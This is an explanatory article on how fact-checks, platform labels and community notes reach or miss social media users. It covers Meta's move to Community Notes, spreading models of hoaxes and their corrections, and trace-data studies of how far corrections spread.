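# How corrections spread, or fail to spread, across social media platforms

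## What counts as a correction and how it can reach people

In research on social media, a correction is any message that says a claim is false or misleading and explains why. Professional fact-checkers write some corrections, companies place others on posts, and ordinary users write many more, as replies or as short notes beneath a post. Researchers study how many falsehoods are corrected, how soon, and whether people who saw a falsehood also see its correction.

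An invented case shows how a correction can reach some copies of a false story and miss others. On Monday morning somebody in Ohio posts a photograph of a burnt-out warehouse on Facebook and writes that the county's ballots for next week's election were inside. By noon 300 people have reshared the post, and another 40 have retold the story in their own words with other pictures. On Tuesday a fact-checking organisation publishes an article showing that the warehouse held furniture and that the ballots are safe in the courthouse. A Facebook user writes a short note linking to the article. On Wednesday evening, after enough raters have approved it, the note appears beneath the original post and its reshares, but not beneath the 40 rewritten posts. Meanwhile, one reader has saved the photograph and uploaded it to TikTok with a spoken version of the story. The video has no note or link to the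 article, and someone has forwarded it to a family WhatsApp group.

Dozens of posts here repeat one claim, that the county's ballots burned. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and a post is one instance of someone publishing it. Fact-checkers assess claims, but notes and labels are attached to posts, so a fact-checker can completely settle whether the claim is true while nearly all the posts that repeat it go unmarked. The story is misinformation, meaning false or misleading content, whatever the first poster believed. It is also disinformation if that person meant to deceive.

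### The kinds of correction

A fact-check is an article in which a professional fact-checking organisation assesses a claim. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking outlet, describes the work as original reporting from primary sources, interviews, public data and analysis. The article has its own web address, separate from any false post. People find it by searching, following the outlet or opening a link someone has shared. The link can be shared anywhere, including in a private chat, but nothing directs it to the people who saw the false claim.

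A reply is the simplest kind of correction. Any user can immediately reply to a false post and say that it is wrong. The reply appears among the others in the thread, so only people who open the thread will see it.

A platform label is a notice that the company places on a post. Since 2016, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp, has run a programme that ties such labels to the work of fact-checkers. Organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, a professional body, rate posts as false or misleading, and Meta decides how to respond. It may show the post to fewer people, add context to it and notify those who shared it, according to LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 fact-checking organisations in Latin America. The post stays up. Meta's automated systems can also find and label other posts that repeat the claim, which is known as claim matching.

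Some labels, called provenance labels, describe only how an image, video or sound file was made. YouTube's *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos* mentions the platform's rule that uploaders must disclose altered or synthetic content. TikTok identifies some AI-generated files by Content Credentials, a record embedded in the file. Provenance labels do not settle whether a claim is true, because a genuine photograph, such as the one of the Ohio warehouse, can accompany a false claim.

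Community notes are short corrections that users write and rate and that the platform shows beneath a post. X and Meta, which both call their programmes Community Notes, publish a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful, a requirement called bridging. On Meta's apps a note can have up to 500 characters and must link to a source. Under Meta's *Community Notes*, the company's public rules as of September 2026, the note appears on the post and on its reshares. Contributors can also vote to add it to identical or nearly identical posts, but only in the same app. Meta does not penalise a post for having a note, though it may show a post to fewer people after a fact-checker's rating.

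These kinds of correction can draw on one another. The Ohio note relied on a fact-check, and some real notes do too. RMIT's *The Repost #05* (2025) reports that seven per cent of English-language notes on X refer to fact-checkers. A fact-checker's reporting can also reach a note indirectly, through a news story that the note cites.

Unlike articles, notes and labels are seen by everyone who comes to the post afterwards, but only while the post itself is visible. In a submission to its Oversight Board, the body it funds to review its moderation decisions, Meta (2025) explained that a note disappears when the author deletes the post or makes it private. If the Ohio poster deleted the original on Thursday, the note would disappear too, but the 40 rewritten versions and the TikTok video would remain. The fact-check article would also remain, but it would still have to reach readers.

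People who saw the post before the note appeared are harder to reach. Meta notifies some of those who reposted it, commented on it or asked for a note. Hutchinson (2026) recounts in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* that X has sent similar notifications since 2023. In July 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, announced that the platform would also send them as chat messages. Both systems rely on engagement, so someone who read the Ohio post on Monday and scrolled on would not be notified.

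### Meta's move from fact-checkers to notes

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and adopt community notes modelled on X's, according to a PBS News report that day, *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025). Meta set 18 March as the start of testing, by which time about 200,000 people had signed up as potential contributors, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company built its first version on X's published algorithm. It has since ended the US fact-checking programme.

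In November 2025 the Oversight Board accepted a request from Meta for advice on which countries, if any, to leave out when expanding Community Notes abroad. Meta suggested possible grounds for exclusion, including weak press freedom, government restrictions on the internet and low digital literacy. It also noted that bridging needs people who reliably disagree, which raises a difficulty in countries where the main divisions are between ethnic groups, not political camps. On 26 March 2026 the Board advised Meta to give most weight to factors that make notes themselves likely to cause harm, and to hold back in countries with those factors until it could show that it had reduced the risk. In June Meta agreed to follow the recommendation in part, according to *Community Notes PAO*, its record of the exchange.

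On 9 September 2026 Meta announced a test of Community Notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America, including Mexico and Argentina. Users can sign up as contributors, but the public sees no notes during the test. The 14 fact-checking organisations that work with Meta in the region continue their work. Meta says it will begin publishing notes, and move away from the fact-checkers, in any country where it is confident that the system works well. It has not given a date or said what result would lead it to keep the fact-checkers. Mündges (2026) criticises the lack of such a criterion in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*.

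The Oversight Board objected within a day, arguing that Community Notes are not an adequate replacement for fact-checking, partly because they often rely on it, in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). LatamChequea asked Meta to run the two side by side. Its members have an interest in the outcome, since some take part in the fact-checking programme, but the objection about dependence holds regardless of who makes it, because notes cannot cite fact-checks that nobody had the money to write.

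### What each platform runs

TikTok has kept both community notes and fact-checking. In *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US*, Presser (2025) announced that Footnotes, TikTok's version of community notes, was opening to US users on 30 July 2025 with nearly 80,000 qualified contributors. The announcement presented the feature as an addition to TikTok's labels, search banners and fact-checking programme. A new company took over the US service in January 2026. Its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes a store of previously fact-checked claims that moderators consult when they judge a video.

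YouTube began testing notes in 2024. Users write the notes, but outside evaluators, who also assess YouTube's search results and recommendations, rate them. This difference from the other systems matters for comparisons. According to YouTube's help page *Write notes on videos*, only channels in the United States that use English can write notes, and new writers go through a waitlist. Neither company seems to have moved beyond the trial stage, since *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) still described both systems as tests in November 2026.

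The table leaves out replies and links to fact-checks, which users can post on any of these services.

| Platform | Correction systems | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| X | Community Notes | Chuai and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States | Community Notes; no fact-checking partners | Meta, September 2026 |
| The same apps in sixteen Latin American countries | Labels based on fact-checkers' ratings; Community Notes in a test without public notes | Meta, September 2026 |
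| The same apps elsewhere | Labels based on fact-checkers' ratings, where Meta has partners | Meta, September 2026 |
| TikTok | Labels, search banners and fact-checking partners; Footnotes on trial in the United States | TikTok, April 2026, on fact-checking; Chuai and colleagues, November 2026, on Footnotes |
| YouTube | Information panels; notes on trial, with writers in the United States only | Chuai and colleagues, November 2026, on notes |
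| Bluesky | Labels from independent services that each user chooses to follow | Feature dates from 2024; may have changed |
| Telegram | A tool for adding a fact-checker's text to a post | Feature dates from 2024; may have changed |
| WhatsApp | No Community Notes on messages; fact-checkers run tiplines, numbers to which users can forward doubtful messages | Meta, September 2026, on notes |

### Separate audiences, rules and data

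The correction systems in the table are not connected to one another. A note that raters approve on X does not appear on Instagram. Meta matches notes to copies only within each app, so a note on a Facebook post does not pass automatically to the same picture on Instagram. When someone uploaded the Ohio photograph to TikTok, TikTok's separate correction system had to start again, so the uploader did not need to evade anything.

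National borders also divide audiences within a single app. Meta currently shows notes only in the United States, the one country where it has fully launched them, so a reader in Toronto would see the Ohio post without its note. Fact-checkers outside the United States still rate posts for Meta, but according to Mündges, the company discourages them from labelling publishers based in other countries. A falsehood from a US publisher can therefore circulate abroad with neither a note nor a fact-checker's label. TikTok also separates users by country in its terms. It gave US users their own set in January 2026, as Open Terms Archive's *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations* documents.

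Researchers have more access to data from some platforms than from others. X publishes its notes, the ratings and the algorithm that selects among them. According to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, Meta and TikTok offer nothing close to this. TikTok's US terms also forbid automated data collection without written approval. Researchers therefore know far more about notes on X than about notes anywhere else, and findings from X may not carry over to a service such as YouTube, where the raters are not volunteers.

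Private messaging is even harder to study. Only the people in a WhatsApp chat can read its messages, which are encrypted, so outsiders cannot count the copies of a claim or attach a note to one. Some corrections do reach closed spaces. A note on a public Facebook post stays visible when a user shares the post into a private group, but a screenshot taken before the note appeared shows only the false claim.

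### Coverage, delay and reach

Coverage is the share of false claims or posts that receive any correction. Delay is the time between a false post and its correction. Reach is the number of people who see a post or a correction. When a platform does not publish view counts, researchers use reposts or another indicator of attention instead.

Coverage depends heavily on what one counts. In the Ohio case, the single claim got a fact-check, so coverage of claims was complete. Of the 41 Facebook posts that told the story (the original and 40 rewritten versions, excluding reshares), one got a note, so coverage of posts was about 2 per cent. The delay was 60 hours. Suppose the original post got 100,000 views, 90,000 of them before Wednesday evening. The note could then appear with at most a tenth of the views, however persuasive it was.

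Nobody has a complete list of false posts on any real platform, so every estimate of coverage relies on a chosen sample. Indicator began with posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0 per cent of those on Instagram had a corrective note, against 20.5 per cent of those on X. The Instagram posts without one included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme is younger than X's and that notes now go on twice as many posts a day as US fact-checkers used to label. Both Indicator's findings and Meta's claims can be true, because contributors may be adding context to many posts that AFP would never have looked at while missing most of those it checked.

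The same programme looks far stronger when judged by reach. More than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026, according to figures from Meta that Mündges cites. A few notes on very popular posts can reach a large audience, so coverage could still be very low. The figure also doesn't measure how long notes took to appear or how many people saw the posts before then.

Mündges compares the roughly 50,000 notes that US contributors had produced in about a year and a half with the 49.3 million pieces of content in the European Union that got a fact-checking label during 2025. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because one note can now appear on several matching posts, while the European figure counts every labelled copy. He attributes the gap to a need to write and rate a new note for each copy, which does not fit Meta's current rules. Even so, contributors must agree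 that a note belongs on a copy before it appears there, whereas software can label a copy of a fact-checked post immediately.

A correction's coverage, delay and reach depend largely on who has to act before it appears. A reply needs nobody's approval, so it can appear within a minute, but few people may read it. A note has to wait until people who tend to disagree agree on it, and then it reaches only those who are still coming across the post. Labels can cover thousands of copies almost immediately, provided that a fact-checker has already reviewed the claim. When the claim is new, like the one about the Ohio ballots, the first copies spread while the fact-checker is still calling the courthouse.

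## Models of a falsehood and its correction spreading together

The Ohio story passes from user to user, and any correction must later spread through the same network. Researchers mostly model this competition by adapting the mathematics of epidemics, treating a false claim as a virus that people catch from those they are connected to. Such models can show which quantities determine whether a correction prevails and how much difference a delay makes, but they cannot predict how a particular rumour will spread.

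### When a hoax dies out

Tambuscio, Ruffo and colleagues (2015), in *Fact-checking Effect on Viral Hoaxes*, modeled a hoax and its correction as competing contagions. Each user in the model is either susceptible, with no view of the hoax; a believer, who accepts and spreads it; or a "fact checker", professional or not, who rejects it and spreads the debunking.

Users change state in three ways:

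- **Spreading.** At each time step a susceptible user adopts one of the two views from their neighbours with a fixed probability, the spreading rate. Each believing neighbour counts with weight 1 + α and each debunking neighbour with weight 1 − α, where α is the credibility of the hoax, from 0 to just under 1.
- **Verifying.** A believer checks the story with a fixed probability and becomes a fact checker.
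- **Forgetting.** Believers and fact checkers lose interest with a fixed probability and become susceptible again.

If α is 0.5, one believing friend has as much influence as three debunking ones. When a susceptible user with two friends of each kind adopts a view, it will therefore be the hoax three times out of four.

Tambuscio and colleagues derived a condition that guarantees the end of the hoax:

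verifying probability ≥ 2α / (1 − α) × forgetting probability

When α is 0.5, the fraction equals 2, so if a tenth of users forget at each step, a fifth of believers must check the story at each step for the hoax to die out. If only a tenth of believers check it and the spreading rate is 0.5, the formulas predict that about 21 per cent of users will believe the hoax indefinitely.

The spreading rate does not appear in the condition. In the long run, the number of people who adopt a view at each step equals the number who forget one, and credibility and verification determine how the new adopters divide between the hoax and the debunking. Faster sharing helps both equally. This result assumes that both messages travel at the same speed over the same connections, but a community note does not spread that way.

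Tambuscio and colleagues concluded from simulations on artificial networks of 1,000 users and a Facebook network of about 4,000 that relatively little fact-checking can remove even a very credible hoax. Their formula supports this conclusion only when people forget slowly. If the hoax's credibility (α) is 0.8 and a tenth of users forget it at each step, four in five believers would have to check the story at every step to remove it.

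The condition also describes only the final state. A hoax about next week's election can satisfy it but take a month to die out, and so still mislead voters on election day. The model assumes that debunking begins immediately and that all users are equally gullible, and it had not been compared with the spread of real hoaxes.

A follow-up by Tambuscio, Oliveira and colleagues (2016), *Network Segregation in a Model of Misinformation and Fact-checking*, relaxed one of these assumptions by dividing users into a gullible group and a sceptical one and varying the number of links between them. When people forgot slowly, separating the groups increased the number of believers, because fewer debunkers could reach the gullible. When people forgot quickly, separation did not change the total, and links between the groups mainly carried the hoax to the sceptics. In this model, therefore, more contact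 between the groups does not always reduce the number of believers. *Stochastic Delayed Dynamics of Rumor Propagation with Awareness and Fact-Checking* (2026) adds the missing delay, allowing time for people to process information and for institutions to respond.

### Where to start a correction, and how soon

In *Limiting the spread of misinformation in social networks*, Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2011) asked where a correction should begin. In their model, a false message starts from one user, and somebody notices it after a delay. That person can persuade a limited number of users, say ten, to start spreading a rival message. The problem is to choose the ten so that the fewest people end up accepting the falsehood.

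The most popular users may not be the best ones to start a correction. A celebrity who has already accepted the falsehood cannot start it, while an obscure user who links an untouched community to the rest of the network could protect that whole community. Finding the best ten users is computationally impractical in a large network because there are so many possible combinations. Budak and colleagues showed that, in several versions of the problem, a step-by-step method comes provably close to the best result. It picks the user who would protect the most people, then repeatedly adds the user who would protect the most additional people. In most of their experiments, choosing the best-connected users did about as well.

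This problem fits a health agency deciding whom to ask for help better than it fits community notes. A note appears beneath the false post, so its starting point is fixed. Its success depends more on when it appears and how strongly it discourages sharing.

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, studied both with a model fitted to about 10.4 million posts on Twitter, now X, from 454 bursts of false or misleading claims during the 2020 US election. In their model, each post draws attention to a story, and posts from accounts with more followers draw more. Attention fades with time. The amount of attention in one five-minute interval determines the expected number of posts in the next.

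They then reran the bursts with different countermeasures. Removing every post about a story after 30 minutes cut total posts by 93.8 per cent, but waiting four hours cut them by only 55.6 per cent. A nudge applied from the start, which made users 10 per cent less likely to spread a story, cut posts by 26.4 per cent. The reduction was larger than 10 per cent because each prevented post would have led to others.

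Slowing a story down worked nearly as well as removing it. A 10 per cent cut in "virality", the model's measure of attention, prevented 45.3 per cent of posts even when it began after four hours. Virality is on a logarithmic scale, so a 10 per cent cut in it can reduce the expected number of posts by far more than 10 per cent. A label that deters one user in ten would therefore not necessarily have the same effect.

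Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue for combining weak measures. Their modest package slowed 5 per cent of stories after two hours and removed a fifth of those after four hours. It also nudged all users by 10 per cent, kept existing bans in place, and banned verified or widely followed accounts that joined in three separate false stories. The package cut posts by 53.3 per cent. A more aggressive package, with faster responses and a nudge twice as strong, cut them by 63.0 per cent, about ten percentage points more.

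Like the simulated nudge, notes leave the post up and discourage sharing, but the nudge reaches everybody from the first minute. The model also covers a single platform, assumes that seeing a story once is enough for a user to share it, and leaves out stories that kept circulating because of news coverage. It reproduced the total number of posts in the data well, but nobody has tested its predictions about countermeasures in the field. Such a test would require a platform to try the countermeasures on millions of users.

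How quickly an intervention loses its value depends on the material. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) uses measured delays in the removal of illegal content to simulate the effect of removal. In the simulation, removal still has some effect after several days but almost none after a couple of weeks.

### A simple accounting rule

A rough estimate of what corrections achieve needs no simulation:

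share of spread prevented = coverage × share of spread still to come when the correction appears × cut in spread after that

Suppose notes appear on 20 per cent of false posts, and a typical note arrives with 30 per cent of the post's reposts still to come and halves those remaining reposts. The notes then prevent 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 per cent, of all reposts of false posts. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

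| Invented case | Coverage | Still to come | Cut after that | Spread prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 30% | 50% | 3% |
| Notes stop all later reposts | 20% | 30% | 100% | 6% |
| Notes appear at once | 20% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Every false post gets a note | 100% | 30% | 50% | 15% |

Here, making the note perfectly persuasive helps less than perfecting either of the other two factors, because persuasion was already the strongest of the three. The last factor is the effect after the note, which is the percentage cut in engagement once the note appears. Multiplying it by the share of engagement still to come gives the lifetime effect, the percentage cut in a post's total engagement, which is 15 per cent at the starting point. The two effects can differ widely in practice. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter,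 Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated that notes on X cut reposts by 46.1 per cent after they appeared and by 11.6 per cent over a post's lifetime.

The rule can mislead if coverage means the share of false posts corrected rather than the share of their spread, unless the corrected posts are typical. If one false post has 910 reposts and nine others have ten each, a note on the first covers 10 per cent of the posts but 91 per cent of the reposts.

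The cut in reposts must also include knock-on effects. An experiment may show that a note makes each reader 30 per cent less likely to repost, but the total could fall further, since every missing repost also removes the ones it would have led to. Other users' reactions can have the opposite effect. *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation built from 819,952 Italian-language posts and reshares about COVID-19 vaccines to compare two ways of estimating the effect of a ban. One deletes the banned users' activity from a finished record, while the other bans them during the simulation so that everyone else can react. When the method for choosing whom to ban was good at identifying spreaders of low-quality content, deletion significantly overstated the benefit, because the remaining users reshared more such content. Notes are milder than bans, but readers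 who skip one false post may likewise share another.

### Two connected platforms

The rule assumes that posts on one platform don't lead to posts on another. Suppose instead that a story circulates on platforms A and B, and that each post leads on average to 1.1 new posts on its own platform and 0.2 on the other. If each platform has 100 posts, each will gain 130 in the next step, 110 from its own users and 20 from the other platform. The story therefore grows by a factor of 1.3 per step. It keeps growing as long as this factor is above 1 and starts to die out if the factor falls below 1.

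If corrections on A halve same-platform spread there, from 1.1 to 0.55, 100 posts on each platform lead to 75 on A at the next step (55 from A and 20 from B) and still 130 on B. One step later A has about 67 and B has 158. Posts on A then start to rise again as more and more arrive from B. Eventually A has about a third as many posts as B, and both grow by a factor of about 1.17 per step, which is the largest eigenvalue of the two-by-two table of rates. If corrections halve same-platform spread on both platforms, each goes from 100 posts to 75, and the factor is 0.75.

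| New posts on A and B together | Start | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 200 | 260 | 743 | 2,757 |
| Corrections on A only | 200 | 205 | 342 | 732 |
| Corrections on both | 200 | 150 | 47 | 11 |

By acting alone, A reduces the number of new posts by almost three-quarters by the tenth step, but it cannot end the story. Even if A stopped all spread within its own platform, the number of new posts would still grow by a factor of about 1.14 per step, because B can sustain the story by itself. Spread between platforms can also sustain a story that would die out on either platform alone. If each post leads to 0.9 new posts on its own platform and 0.2 on the other, the combined factor is 1.1.

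The example assumes constant rates and an endless audience, so its later steps overstate the growth of a real rumour. It also assumes that a correction on A does not affect the posts that A's users carry to B. If the correction halved those posts as well, the factor would fall only slightly further, to 1.13.

Physicists model the general case as a multiplex network, in which each platform is a layer and the same person may spread a story on one layer but not on another. According to the review *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026), the coupled layers share a single outbreak threshold, so a story's growth rate within one platform does not by itself determine whether the story will die out there.

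### When people move as well as posts

In the two-platform example, action on A can only help B. Murdock, Carley and Yağan (2024) found in *An agent-based model of cross-platform information diffusion and moderation* that such action can do harm once users react to it. They simulated 1,000 users of Twitter and Reddit, a site made up of topic-based communities, over two weeks. In the main scenarios, 25 users persistently spread true statements and 25 spread false ones, all starting on the same platform. Moderators removed false posts and banned repeat offenders on Twitter, Reddit, both or neither. Each time a user had a post removed or was banned, they might shift their later visits to the other platform.

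When both Reddit and Twitter moderated, ordinary users were more aware of the true statements than of the false ones. When only one platform moderated, the other mostly ended up worse off than if neither had. In the worst case, the spreaders started on Reddit and only Reddit moderated. They moved to Twitter, where information travels faster in the model, and awareness of the false statements rose across the two platforms combined. About 56 per cent of tweets then contained falsehoods, compared with 34 per cent when only Twitter moderated.

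In those runs, no ordinary user visited both platforms. When half of them did, the balance of awareness generally shifted towards the true statements, because these users also carried accurate information between the platforms. Reddit's users were an exception when the spreaders started on Reddit and Reddit applied moderation, because spreaders who had left for Twitter could still influence people who used both.

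The harmful result depends on the assumption that each removal or ban drives people away with the same probability. A note doesn't delete the post or restrict the author's account, so it may give authors less reason to leave. The simulated users also had no tendency to connect with like-minded people, and no algorithm recommended content based on their tastes. Murdock and colleagues therefore show that correcting one platform could harm another, but not how often it does.

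### Quantities to measure

Researchers need several kinds of data to replace the invented numbers with real ones. For the accounting rule, they need coverage weighted by spread, the timing of both the spread and the correction, and an estimate of how widely a post would have spread without its note, which no record shows directly. For the two-platform calculation, they must trace one claim across services and separate posts that crossed over from posts written independently, because only posts that crossed over count towards the 0.2.

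The probabilities in the hoax model are harder to obtain. A platform records that a user stopped posting about burnt ballots, but not whether that user checked the story, forgot it or still believes it. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to ask people, preferably in an experiment that randomly decides who sees the correction.

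## Counting how far falsehoods and fact-checks spread on one platform

Posts, reposts and links leave dated records, which researchers call trace data. Researchers use them to measure how many posts repeated a claim, how late the fact-check came and how many posts linked to it. Most such studies begin with claims that fact-checkers have already assessed, so they cannot measure coverage, the share of claims that get fact-checked. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) began with the rumours instead in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*.

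### Rumours in the 2022 US midterms

Between 5 September and 1 December 2022, a group of academic organisations monitored Twitter for false, misleading or unsupported stories about the US midterm elections. The group discarded duplicates, very broad stories and ones that hardly spread, leaving 135 single-claim rumours and more than 1.8 million posts about them. Wack, Duskin and Hodel then searched Google for fact-checks of each rumour. They accepted only articles that called themselves fact-checks, addressed that particular rumour, appeared after it, and came from outlets with high credibility ratings and no marked political bias.

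They found 164 fact-checks, which covered 63 of the rumours, or 47 per cent. Weighting the rumours by number of posts raises coverage only to 52 per cent.

Whether fact-checkers addressed a rumour depended more on the type of claim than on its popularity. They addressed all nine rumours about statistically improbable results, but only six of the 32 about people being kept from voting. Wack and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a claim can be disproved. A journalist can compare a suspicious vote total with official records, but may have no way to test one voter's account of being turned away. Coverage was 54 per cent for rumours that spread unusually fast on their first day and 45 per cent for the rest.

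Fact-checkers covered 52 per cent of right-leaning rumours and 21 per cent of left-leaning ones, but only 19 rumours leaned left. Wack and colleagues found little sign of a partisan effect after accounting for the type of claim and other characteristics.

The median delay between a rumour's first post and its first fact-check was four days, and for 32 per cent of the fact-checked rumours it was more than a week. By the time of the typical fact-check, users had written 79 per cent of the posts. Activity usually peaked three days before the fact-check, so anyone who compared the number of posts before and after it would credit it with a decline that had already begun.

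For Twitter, coverage in the accounting rule from the previous section is 52 per cent, and the share of spread still to come is about 21 per cent. Even if every fact-check had ended its rumour the moment it appeared, the fact-checks would together have prevented only about 11 per cent of all the posts (0.52 × 0.21). This upper limit is approximate because the 21 per cent is for all the fact-checked rumours combined, and individual rumours varied widely.

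Few people on Twitter shared the fact-checks. Wack and colleagues found 12,510 posts that linked to one and 1,045,373 other posts about the same rumours, so posts with fact-check links made up 1.2 per cent of the total. They also estimated each user's political side from the prominent accounts they reposted. The table shows who wrote the posts about the rumours and who posted the links.

| Users | Posts about left-leaning rumours | Posts about right-leaning rumours | Fact-check links on left-leaning rumours | Fact-check links on right-leaning rumours |
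|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 97% | 16% | 85% | 80% |
| Neutral | 1% | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| Right-leaning | 1% | 74% | 9% | 10% |

Left-leaning users therefore posted most of the fact-checks of each side's rumours. Even so, only 4.15 per cent of them shared any fact-check, compared with 0.30 per cent of right-leaning users.

Wack and colleagues conclude that fact-checks almost always circulated within one political camp, but this describes reposts better than replies. Of the replies containing a fact-check link, 43 per cent were from left-leaning users to right-leaning ones, and another 20 per cent were from neutral users to right-leaning ones. The fact-checks that crossed the political divide mostly did so as replies, which are easy to miss.

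### Why the ratios differ so much

The midterm data contain about one fact-check link for every 84 other posts. Other studies of Twitter report ratios much closer to even, mainly because they count different things.

*Hoaxy* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2016) introduced a tool that tracks links to particular websites. Over about three months from October 2015, the tool recorded 1,287,769 tweets linking to 71 sites known for false news and 154,526 linking to six fact-checking sites, a ratio of roughly eight to one. The ratio depends partly on the choice of sites and partly on a few very active accounts. Users who shared links to the false news sites posted 7.5 each on average, compared with two for users who shared fact-checks.

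Shao and colleagues also estimated the lag between the sharing of false news and the sharing of fact-checks. They shifted the fact-check record backwards and forwards in time until its rises and falls best matched those of false news, at about 13 hours. This figure compares the two streams of sharing regardless of what the tweets were about, whereas the four days in the midterm study run from a claim's first appearance to the publication of its own fact-check. Shao and colleagues examined only a couple of individual stories, including a rumour that the actor Alan Rickman had not really died. The peaks for those stories lined up fairly well, but the number of tweets was small.

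Two studies matched fact-checks to specific falsehoods. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* searched 60 million tweets from around the 2017 French presidential election for links to stories listed by Decodex, a fact-checking database run by the newspaper *Le Monde*. Users shared the false stories 4,888 times and the debunking articles 1,275 times, or 27.3 shares per false story and 7.1 per debunking. The count may have missed debunkings in other newspapers. Burel, Farrell and Alani found in 2021 that COVID-19 misinformation appeared in three times as many Twitter posts as the corresponding fact-checks. Alani and Burel (2025) cite this result in *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* as a reason for platforms to promote corrections actively.

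Another COVID-19 study found roughly equal numbers of tweets spreading and refuting misinformation. For *The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation*, Micallef, He and colleagues (2020) collected 155,468 English-language tweets from the first months of the pandemic about false cures, such as garlic, and the theory that 5G phone masts were to blame. They labelled 4,800 tweets by hand and trained software to classify the rest. The software identified 33,237 tweets that spread misinformation and 33,413 that refuted it.

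The ratio is even because Micallef and colleagues counted every tweet that disputed a false claim, with or without a source. Two-thirds of the refuting tweets contained no link, and only 4 per cent of the links in the rest led to a fact-checking site, so about 440 tweets linked to one. Adding the 441 tweets from fact-checkers' own accounts gives fewer than three fact-check tweets for every hundred that spread misinformation, which is much closer to the midterm figure.

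Both ways of counting are valid, but the broad one includes many messages that are unlikely to correct anyone. In one tweet that the software classed as a refutation, the user only asks how anybody can seriously believe the 5G theory. The user gives no reason to doubt the theory, so the tweet is not a correction in the sense used here. Micallef and colleagues also found more swearing in refutations without links than in the misinformation. The software also misclassified some tweets, and a theory as odd as the 5G one may attract more ridicule than a plausible rumour about ballots.

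| Study | Counted as false | Counted as correcting | False posts per correcting post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wack and colleagues | All other posts about the fact-checked rumours | Posts linking to a fact-check of the rumour | 84 |
| Shao and colleagues | Links to 71 false news sites | Links to six fact-checking sites | 8 |
| *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* | Links to listed false stories | Links to debunkings of them | 4 |
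| Burel and colleagues | Posts containing misinformation | Posts containing the matching fact-checks | 3 |
| Micallef and colleagues | Posts that spread a false claim | Posts that dispute one | 1 |

The top row somewhat overstates the imbalance, because some of the other posts about the midterm rumours disputed them without linking to a fact-check.

### Snopes links on Facebook

A link to a fact-check can do more if it appears next to the falsehood. Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Rumor Cascades*, studied this on Facebook, where most of them worked. They looked for photo comments, posted in July and August 2013, that linked to Snopes, a website that investigates rumours. These comments led them to 16,672 cascades, each made up of an original post and all its reshares, with 62.5 million shares in all.

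Users were 4.4 times as likely to delete their reshare of a false rumour if it had received a comment with a Snopes link. Friggeri and colleagues compared reshares of the same rumour, so the difference is not only due to some rumours being more embarrassing than others. But they did not assign the comments at random, and people whose friends argue with them may both receive more such comments and delete more posts for other reasons.

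The cascades mostly continued after someone posted a comment linking to Snopes. Resharing of a false rumour dipped just after the comment appeared, but there was little lasting effect. A comment appears on one person's reshare, so anyone who sees the photograph through another friend will not see it. Friggeri and colleagues estimated that only about 3.5 in every 1,000 shares of a false rumour received a Snopes link. One false tip, on how to recognise a two-way mirror, received 1,346 of these comments, while users shared it 140,331 times.

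These corrections failed more because they covered too little of each cascade than because they came late. For false rumours, 51.9 per cent of reshares came after the first Snopes comment, whereas in the midterms only about a fifth of posts came after the fact-check. Among reshares that received a Snopes link, the median delay was 1.3 hours. Commenters could post links this quickly because Snopes had often covered the rumour long before. For example, a chain message promising money in a month with five Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays, supposedly a once-in-823-years event, had been circulating on Facebook since 2010.

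Commenters also linked to Snopes sooner and more often for false rumours than for true ones. Research on Reddit found the same difference in speed, according to *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026).

Friggeri and colleagues found that parodies of a Facebook rumour spread almost as widely as the rumour itself. In 2011 users copied and pasted 12.7 million posts warning that Facebook would soon charge for access. Serious posts explaining that this was a hoax reached about 5,000 copies, while three parodies reached more than 8.6 million. One parody told readers to dance the Macarena naked on the dining table to keep their accounts free. Nearly two-thirds of the people who posted the most popular parody had a friend who had posted the original, so it was circulating among people likely to have seen the rumour. However, a parody can make a rumour look silly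 without explaining what is wrong with it, and the study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

### Comparing false stories with true ones

The best-known study of falsehoods on social media, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), compared how true and false stories spread on Twitter but did not measure corrections. It analysed about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, using the verdicts of fact-checking organisations to classify the stories. The largest 1 per cent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000. False stories also travelled faster and were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted, according to Mother Jones' *Twitter Users Spread Fake News Farther and Faster Than the Truth* (2018).

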